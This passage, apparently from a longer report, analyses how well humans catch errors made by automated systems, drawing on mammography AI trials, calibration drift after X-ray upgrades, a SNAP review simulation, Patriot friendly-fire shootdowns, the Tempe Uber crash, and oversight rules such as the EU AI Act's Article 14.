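An overconfident program also decides more cases alone. Suppose the program in our screening example counts its evidence twice. An image that should change a woman's odds of cancer by a factor of 10, in either direction, then changes them by a factor of 100. As a result, more women fall outside the band that goes to the radiologist. The table compares this error with scores that are all half a standard deviation too low or too high.

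| | Well calibrated | Overconfident | Scores too low | Scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the radiologist reads | 3,637 | 1,648 | 2,157 | 5,028 |
| Cancers the program clears | 1.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Healthy women the program recalls | 313 | 598 | 91 | 864 |
| Total misses, independent errors | 6 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| Total misses, correlation of 0.5 | 14 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| Total false alarms | 493 | 680 | 197 | 1,115 |

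Overconfidence more than halves the radiologist's work, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement. The program clears three times as many cancers and recalls nearly twice as many healthy women without a second opinion. Total misses barely change, because it also recalls some women whose cancers the radiologist would have missed. Scores that are too low harm detection more, raising misses from 6 to 12, while reducing the workload and false alarms.

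The row for correlated errors uses our earlier assumption about how the two readers' impressions of cancers overlap, and keeps their false alarms independent. The well-calibrated program passes 25 cancers to the radiologist, who misses 5 of them if the errors are independent and 13 if they are correlated. The program's scores for those cancers are uncertain because the cancers are hard to see, and many are hard for the radiologist too. If the scores are also too low, the clinic misses 18 cancers, only slightly fewer than the 20 the radiologist would miss without the program.

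### Learning where the person goes wrong

A clinic that used a radiologist's average miss rate to decide which cases the program should hand over would overestimate how well the radiologist reads those cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes a method from the previous year that trained the program without regard to the expert, then estimated the uncertainty of each and compared them. The 2020 paper belongs to later work in which the program is trained using both its own error pattern and a particular expert's, so that it learns to handle the cases it will keep given what that expert does well.

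In medicine, the best-known version is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from researchers at Google, DeepMind and partner institutions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, a 2022 preprint published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC adds a small model that uses only the diagnostic program's score to choose between the program's answer and the clinicians'. It leaves the program itself unchanged, which matters because hospitals often can't modify a commercial product.

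To train that model, a hospital needs a set of past cases with the program's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each. CoDoC estimates how often clinicians and the program are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then weights the two kinds of error and defers to clinicians wherever they have the advantage. The program usually keeps the cases with very low or very high scores (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

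The edges of the band are hard to find when there are few cancers, because many pairs of cut-offs may work equally well on past cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the score distributions before comparing clinicians with the program, so that a few chance results don't determine the cut-offs. For British mammograms, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the model to 12,169 cases, only 243 of which were cancers, and used a larger set to choose how much smoothing to use. They then tested it on 25,856 other women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

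| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set to favour specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

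When CoDoC was set for higher specificity and deferred to double reading, it did slightly better than double reading alone on both measures. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives and 66% less clinical work, although the specificities in the table imply that the reduction in false positives was closer to 20%.

Their other comparisons are less convincing. They allowed a shortfall of up to 5 percentage points before calling a result inferior. Double reading had a false-positive rate of 3.9%, so the rate could more than double without being called inferior. They also claimed that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

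The results may also not carry over to a working clinic, because the clinicians had made their decisions years earlier, among ordinary cases, and might read differently if a program passed them only difficult ones. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical". CoDoC also relies on differences in performance between the program and the clinicians. For two of five tuberculosis programs, the researchers found that no deferral strategy based on the score could have produced a significant improvement.

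Dividing cases between people and programs can greatly reduce people's workload when the two have different strengths. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* used a similar approach to judge scarring of the liver. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, and the program was better at early scarring. The combined system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

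### One radiologist or two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides much stronger evidence about a more cautious design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

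The radiologists could see the score throughout. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists had instructions to turn on these marks only at the end of their reading, and to recall the women the software flagged as extra-high risk, roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results. The main question was whether the AI group would have more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and either before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

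| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings and had no clear increase in false positives (772, against 765). Its interval-cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result met the trial's test, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it doesn't establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on material from *The Lancet*, nevertheless presents the 12% difference as a reduction caused by AI. So does a radiologist in Science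 Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026).

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031) but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, and the AI group had 65 more known cancers. Random assignment should have made the true number of cancers similar in both groups. Some of the difference may disappear when the next screening finds similar cancers in the control group, some may be chance, and some may be cancers that would never have caused harm. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring about this last possibility, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive and there was no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

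At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial did not test rule-out triage without human reading. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, so it did not test triage alone. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists less inclined to recall low-risk women and more alert when the risk was high. The trial shows that the whole package worked in one Swedish region with one program and one type of machine, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning the second reader by risk. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculated a pooled result for MASAI and two other prospective studies, but advised against using it because the studies addressed different questions.

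The program was slightly miscalibrated in the trial. Its makers had set it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but it gave that score to only 7.2%, so about 1,500 fewer women than expected had a second reader. Under rule-out triage, an error in that direction would have left more women with no reader.

The radiologists also recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high scores, though they had been told to recall most of them. If the program had recalled all 655 itself, as it might under deferral, there would have been about 400 more recalls, an increase of more than a third. A few of those women may have had cancers that the radiologists missed, but most of the extra recalls would probably have been false alarms.

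### A second check after the radiologist decides

In PRAIM, the German study discussed earlier, people still read every case. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports PRAIM's results for 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. For about 1.5%, it prepared a warning, called the safety net, that appeared only if a radiologist using the software judged the case normal.

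On suspicious cases, the radiologist makes a first judgement before any warning appears, so the warning can't influence it. As in Aberdeen's additional review, a missing warning also can't lead the radiologist to dismiss a suspicion. The normal tag can influence the first judgement, because the radiologist can see it in the worklist before opening the images.

Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, 204 (12%) were found after a reader accepted the AI's warning. The researchers' claim that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers may be too strong, because each woman had two human readers and the other reader might have flagged some of them.

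After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar. Before adjustment, the increase was about 8%. The researchers adjusted the figures because radiologists had chosen when to use the AI software, and some used it for cases tagged normal but switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. They also checked the result in several ways, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of its authors worked for the program's maker.

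The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the cases tagged normal, reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls would have been 15% lower than in the comparison group, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. Skipping these cases seems to miss very few cancers because radiologists in the AI group found only 20 among the 154,891 cases tagged normal.

That number may understate what people can find. Radiologists in the comparison group, who did not see the tags, found 25 cancers among 107,164 cases that the program would have tagged normal. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36. The difference could be due to chance or to the radiologists' choice of software, but the tag may also have made them less careful. They spent an average of 39 seconds on cases tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others, although normal images are probably quicker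 to read anyway. Neither count includes cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed.

### Missed flags and failed corrections in benefit payments

A flag is useful only if the person who receives it corrects the error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) treated flagging and correction as separate steps in a simulation of SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Under a new federal law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. States can have experienced staff check cases before payment, but the staff can't check every case.

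The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to check. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model compares the documents in each case and flags specific discrepancies. In combined review, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

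The payment errors came from government records, but the success rates were assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, that staff would correct 80% of the real errors it flagged, and that an ordinary search of one part of a case would succeed half the time. Nobody had tested such an AI on real cases, so the results show how the designs behave under these assumptions, not how well any of them would work in practice.

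Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% limit, combined review brought 26 below it, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Reaching the limit typically cost about seven times as much with risk-based review as with combined review. AI-based review did worst because some errors, such as a job the applicant never reported, don't appear in any document in the file.

Chohlas-Wood then lowered one success rate at a time.

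| | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI-based review | Jurisdictions below 6%, combined review |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags 80%, staff correct 80% | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60%, staff correct 80% | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 80%, staff correct 60% | 17 | 24 |

In AI-based review, missed flags and failed corrections do the same damage, because the error survives either way. In combined review, failed corrections do more damage. Staff can still find an error the AI missed through an ordinary search, provided the case has no other flags, but a case gets no further search if the AI flags the error and the person checking it fails to correct it.

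Under the main assumptions, combined review corrects 74% of errors that the AI could detect in cases with no other flags, if staff have time to finish all the reviews. The AI flags 80% of these errors and staff correct 80% of those flagged, which gives 64%. An ordinary search corrects half of the 20% that the AI misses, which adds 10 percentage points. If the AI flags only 60% of errors, the total falls to 68%. If it still flags 80% but staff correct only 60% of those, the total falls to 58%.

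In another version of combined review, staff also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. This brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit but usually cost more, because staff spent time searching risky cases before they had checked all the flags.

The simulation also assumes that the AI and the staff fail independently. If the errors the AI fails to flag are also hard for people to spot, an ordinary search will correct fewer than half of them, and combined review will be more vulnerable to missed flags than the table suggests.

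## How well can a person supervise a system that acts unless stopped?

Under deferral, nobody checks the cases that the program decides alone. A human on the loop may check any of them, but the system will recall a woman for more tests, stop a benefit payment or brake a car unless that person intervenes first.

### Two chances multiplied together

To correct an error, the supervisor has to look at the case before the action takes effect, and then recognise that the action is wrong. Hence

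share of errors that stand = 1 − (chance of looking in time × chance of recognising the error)

If a supervisor checks half of the system's errors in time to stop them and recognises 60% of the ones they check, they stop 30% of all errors and the other 70% stand. Checking every error in time would still leave 40% standing, and recognising every error in the half they check would leave 50%.

Supervisors also stop some actions that were correct. Suppose the system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and the supervisor stops 2% of the correct decisions they look at. With the same chances as before, they stop 30 errors and 99 correct decisions. Supervision does more good than harm only if

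cost of an error / cost of a wrong stop > (correct decisions × chance of wrongly stopping one) / (errors × chance of recognising one)

Here the right-hand side is 198 / 60, so an error has to be at least 3.3 times as bad as a wrong stop. The chance of looking in time cancels out, because looking more often increases correct and wrong stops in the same proportion. A supervisor with poor judgement therefore does more harm by watching more closely. The supervisor also needs better judgement as the system improves. If only 10 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, an error would have to be about 33 times as bad as a wrong stop.

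### How a wrong threshold uses up attention

Suppose our mammography program sends recall letters by itself, and a supervisor has time to check 300 of its flags before the letters go out. The supervisor picks flags at random, recognises 60% of the false alarms they check, and never holds back a correct recall. We take the thresholds from the two-curve model.

| | Half a standard deviation too strict | As intended | Half a standard deviation too lenient |
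|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 221 | 575 | 1,340 |
| Share of flags the supervisor can check | 100% | 52% | 22% |
| False alarms by the program | 158 | 495 | 1,249 |
| False alarms that stand | 63 | 340 | 1,081 |
| Missed cancers that stand | 37 | 20 | 9 |

The lenient program raises 754 more false alarms than intended, but the supervisor corrects only about 13 more because their time was already full. Nearly all of the extra errors therefore reach the women.

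When the program is too strict, the supervisor checks every flag and has time for 79 more cases. But the 37 missed cancers are among the 9,779 women the program didn't flag, and nothing indicates which of them to check. Checking 79 at random would find about a third of one cancer on average. A manager who judged supervision by the share of flags reviewed would see a score of 100% at the threshold where the program misses the most cancers.

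### Why people miss rare errors

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double steps, as a stand-in for watching a radar screen, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises later research showing that the less often a system fails, the worse its operators are at noticing when it does. Researchers have found this complacency in simulated industrial monitoring and air traffic control, and investigators have found it in aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

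Rarity also affects people who look at every case. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a laboratory experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When the students knew that 10% of the pictures were blasts, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most voters were wrong.

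Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these were blasts. On the other third, they learned the right answer, and their responses determined their ranking. The researchers randomly assigned users to see either 20% or 50% blasts among the feedback images, and to give either a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

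When blasts made up 50% of the feedback images, users missed fewer blasts among the other images and raised more false alarms, even though the mix of those other images had not changed. This suggests that an organisation could keep its supervisors alert by planting known errors among their routine cases. Some of the effect may have been a sensible response to the prizes, though, because answering "no" often scores better when most of the feedback images are harmless.

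The researchers also corrected the stated probabilities with a formula:

corrected log-odds = α × stated log-odds + β

Here α stretches or shrinks a person's stated probabilities, and β moves them all up or down. The researchers estimated both from the feedback images, first for each user and then for the average answer of nine users. These are the results when 20% of the feedback images were blasts.

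| Who judged, and how | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One user, yes or no, or uncorrected probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One user, corrected probability | About 60% | About 3% |
| Nine users, yes or no | 28% | Below 3% |
| Nine users, each corrected | About 55% | Below 3% |
| Nine users, each corrected, then the average corrected | About 9% | About 3% |

Correcting each person's estimates led to more missed blasts. A likely reason is that a mediocre judge who allows properly for the rarity of blasts will seldom give any cell more than a 50% chance of being one, and the researchers counted everything below 50% as a "no". Averaging nine such cautious answers doesn't fix this by itself. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts, and the second correction moved many of these images above 50%. An organisation that recalibrates human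 judgements should therefore recalibrate the final number that triggers the action, and check how this affects misses.

Epping and colleagues also trained image-recognition programs on the labels. Programs trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, not much better than the labels, which missed 28%. If a company retrains its system on its supervisors' decisions, the system can learn to overlook the same rare cases they do.

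The problem is probably worse for supervisors than these experiments suggest. Blasts made up at least 10% of the images, while a good automated system may make only one error in thousands of decisions. The DiagnosUs users could also take as long as they liked over each image.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado, on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

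As a Tornado jet descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew's display wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired at the jet.

The classification was wrong partly because the software's criteria were "very broad". Its programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have, and a descending Tornado met the criteria. In the terms used for mammograms, the threshold was too lenient for where the army used it.

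The crew looked in time, which was the first chance in the formula, but they missed the error, which was the second, because they had almost no evidence against what the display showed. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for another identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace and could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

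Training made the crew even less likely to recognize the false alarm. The army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits in front of a real missile may die, so a wrong stop is far more dangerous than in a screening clinic. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". If so, supervising as instructed did not protect against this error.

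The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, on 2 April. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a military investigation traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, both had told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and the centre ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to prepare to launch. Recognition seems to have failed here too, though the published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. Two batteries of the same kind tracking the same aircraft can easily make the same mistake, just as a second stool test can miss the same cancer as the first, so their matching reports were weaker confirmation than they must have seemed.

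The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootings amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they were also 2 of the system's 11 engagements. When real targets are this rare, a crew should doubt a missile symbol much more than it would in the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for.

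The board described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic and recommended giving operators more control. But by the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado made the decision to fire, so a human was already in the loop on paper. More control would have helped the crew only if they had also had better information. To improve that information, the board wanted the military to repair the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises as well, and to share data between air-defence units.

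### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB investigators reconstructed the six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
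| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, and holds off braking for 1 second without an alert | Looking down |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

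In this case, the operator did not look at the road in time. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react. The operator would probably have recognized the danger easily if she had been looking, because the street was lit, nothing blocked the view, and a person crossing in front of a car is an obvious hazard.

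The operator was at fault, but Uber had made it less likely that anyone would look in time. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, although checks over 11 months had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The operator also had little reason to expect trouble on a route that Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times and that she had completed 73 times herself.

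Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. The pause gave the car time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The worry was reasonable. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents with cars driving themselves, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind, although the NTSB doesn't say whether sudden braking played a part. But the car gave no alert during the pause, when the operator's intervention was most needed.

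An alert at the start of the pause would probably still have come too late. Earlier in the trip, the operator took control 3 seconds after the system warned her that it was switching itself off. That was a single, less urgent case, but 3 seconds is much longer than the 1.2 seconds available before the crash. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road herself, because the system detected its own failure too late to warn her.

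The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber had disabled it while its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, this braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later removed the pause, kept Volvo's braking switched on and put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

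### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and updated it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons and situations. A person can exercise this judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon, without having to approve each shot.

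The directive addresses several things that went wrong with the Patriots. It requires adequate training for operators in a system's limits and an interface that trained operators can easily understand. The military must test a system in realistic conditions, and test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A system that can't keep an engagement within the time and area its commanders intended must end it or request operator input. But the directive sets no minimum for how often an operator must catch an error, so a weapon could comply even if its operators rarely caught errors.

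Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. In terms of the formula, most of these duties concern recognition. The Act doesn't limit how many cases one person may supervise, so an office could give its supervisor 1,340 flags and time to check 300.

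The article's strictest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

If each of the two checkers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% of them if their errors are independent and 12% if the correlation is 0.5, the same shares as for the cancers our two readers missed. The correlation could well be high, because the software picks out strangers whose faces resemble one on the watchlist. The false matches that reach the checkers are therefore mostly lookalikes, which are hard for both even when they work separately.

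Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Do such duties make things worse?

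In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. He argued that the promise of human oversight also makes matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. Officials can adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected, and when it fails, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to be watching.

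The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency would refuse an unsupervised system that gets more than 2% of cases wrong, but accepts one with a 5% error rate because a person will supervise it. If 70% of the errors stand, as in our first example, 3.5% of cases still end in an error, which is more than the 2% the agency would have accepted without a supervisor.

The Tempe crash fits this argument fairly well. Uber's engineers could let the car delay braking because they counted on the operator to step in. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed the company's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

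There is also a good case for keeping the duties. If a system is going to be used anyway, a supervisor who stops 30 of every 100 errors is better than none, provided wrong stops do little harm. The child-welfare workers described earlier show that people can catch a machine's errors when they have evidence of their own. A legal duty also means developers must build in a way to stop the system, and someone must have the authority to use it. The AI Act also sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and record-keeping, so it doesn't rely on oversight alone.

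Green's proposal also keeps human oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and then win public approval. This seems the better rule, because it stops an agency from counting on corrections that nobody has measured. Some of the evidence can be easy to collect. Uber already had video of where its operators were looking, and could have used it to work out how often they were watching the road.

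## How does calibration fail in use, and how is it noticed?

A program's error rates can change after launch even if nobody alters it, so the evidence an agency collected beforehand may no longer be accurate. The best-documented case comes from NHS Grampian, the health board that runs breast screening in Aberdeen.

### An upgrade to the X-ray machines

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested a program called Mia on 55,916 examinations the service had carried out between April 2016 and March 2019. The study was retrospective, so it did not affect the women's care. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron Medical Technologies, supplied a threshold of 0.1117. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers' machines, including those of Grampian's manufacturer,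 but nobody had evaluated it on the machine model Grampian used.

At the supplied threshold, Mia flagged nearly half of the women. It still ranked them very well, with an AUC of 0.95, about the same as the program's in our two-curve model.

The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations from the same service, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, to set a local threshold. Kheiron chose 0.2938. The researchers checked the flags month by month and found that the rate had jumped on four of the five X-ray units, each at a different time. Mia had not changed, but data stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray unit's own software. Mia flagged 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards.

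The first human reader flagged 3.8% to 6.9% a month before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it, with slightly higher sensitivity and specificity. The upgrade apparently changed something in the images that affected Mia but not human readers. The units switched at different times, so a change in the women is an unlikely explanation. If we take the midpoint of each monthly range, the upgrade had the same effect on healthy women as lowering the threshold by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is more than the error in our earlier tables.

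Kheiron finally set one threshold for the old machine software (0.2712) and another for the new (0.4319). The researchers compared the results on the 45,444 examinations they had kept for testing.

| | Supplied threshold | Two local thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

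Sensitivity here counts only cancers that screening had found. At the local thresholds, Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that appeared between screenings. The test examinations came from the same machines and largely the same years as those Kheiron used to set the thresholds, so the study can't show how long they would have kept working.

### What the thresholds would have meant for arbiters

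Suppose Grampian had replaced its second reader with Mia, either reader's flag could keep a case open, and an arbiter settled every disagreement. We assume that Mia and the first reader err independently and that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, as Warren and colleagues estimated.

| Threshold | Arbitrations per 10,000 women | Time, in ordinary readings |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 4,800 | 24,000 |
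| First local threshold, before the upgrade | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| First local threshold, after the upgrade | 3,300 | 16,500 |
| One threshold for each software version | 1,600 | 8,000 |

Replacing the second reader saves 10,000 readings, but at the supplied threshold, arbitration would take more than twice as much time as those readings. The first local threshold would have saved work before the X-ray machine upgrade but added work afterward. Even with the best thresholds, arbiters would see several times as many cases as in ordinary double reading. In three English services that arbitrate only disagreements, they see 270 to 390 cases per 10,000. Without arbiters, a rule of recalling every woman flagged by either the reader or the AI would have recalled about half of all women at the supplied threshold.

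### Mia since then

Aberdeen later used a newer version of Mia on live cases in GEMINI, the study described above. De Vries and colleagues reused the old thresholds when recalibration proved impractical, and they tried to prevent further drift (changes in the program's results over time) by allowing no changes to the X-ray machines during the study. Mia still flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers thought the increase could be natural variation or caused by a change in the machines' software before the study began.

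In *Deephealth Expands Its AI-Powered Cancer Diagnostic and Screening Portfolio* (Axente, 2024), the imaging-software company DeepHealth announced that it had bought Kheiron. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025) then simulated the program's use on 306,839 examinations from three English centres, after confirming its thresholds on separate examinations from the same centres. Two ways of using the program as a second reader cut the number of readings by about 40%, with slightly fewer recalls and almost as many cancers found. Some of the researchers worked for the maker, and the study shows only how the program performs after its threshold has been checked locally.

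### Other causes of drift

A clinic that uses several kinds of mammography machine can have this problem even without upgrading one. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The same threshold flagged 23.5% of women examined on a Siemens device but only 5.0% of those examined on a Philips device. A manager who looked only at the overall rate of 18.6% would not have noticed this difference.

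Calibration can also fail when the examinations used for it come from an unrepresentative age group or the wrong years. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on women aged 40 to 49 and applied them to all ages, false positives rose by 130% to 232%, depending on the program. When they set thresholds on healthy women from 2008 to 2012 and cancers from 2015 to 2019, false positives rose by 87% to 130%. They attributed the second increase mainly to changes in the machines and their software.

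A change in prevalence is harder to spot. If the share of women with cancer fell from 1% to 0.5%, our program would flag 538 women in 10,000 instead of 575, a drop few managers would react to. But only 7% of its flags would be correct, down from 14%, and any probabilities it displayed would overstate the odds of cancer by a factor of two. Prevalence can also rise. Routine screening in Aberdeen found 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the earlier study and 9.7 in GEMINI, perhaps partly because the pandemic had delayed many women's appointments.

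Users change as well. A radiologist may come to rely on a program, or learn to ignore it, while its scores stay the same. So a threshold chosen to suit a service's readers a few years ago may no longer suit them, even if the images look the same as before.

### How Google set its operating points

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes in unusual detail how developers choose thresholds. Google's researchers evaluated their program on 115,973 past examinations from five NHS services and set a separate threshold for each service. They used earlier examinations of other women from that service to find the threshold with the highest sensitivity that it could tolerate clinically and in workload. Warren and colleagues, who used the same program at two centres, report that Google needed 10,000 cases from each.

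Even in the historical data, the program flagged 10.9% of women examined on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor, the Lorad Selenia. Grampian's machines were also Selenia Dimensions. Two programs from different developers flagged too many women on the same model of machine, which suggests that the machine was at least part of the cause.

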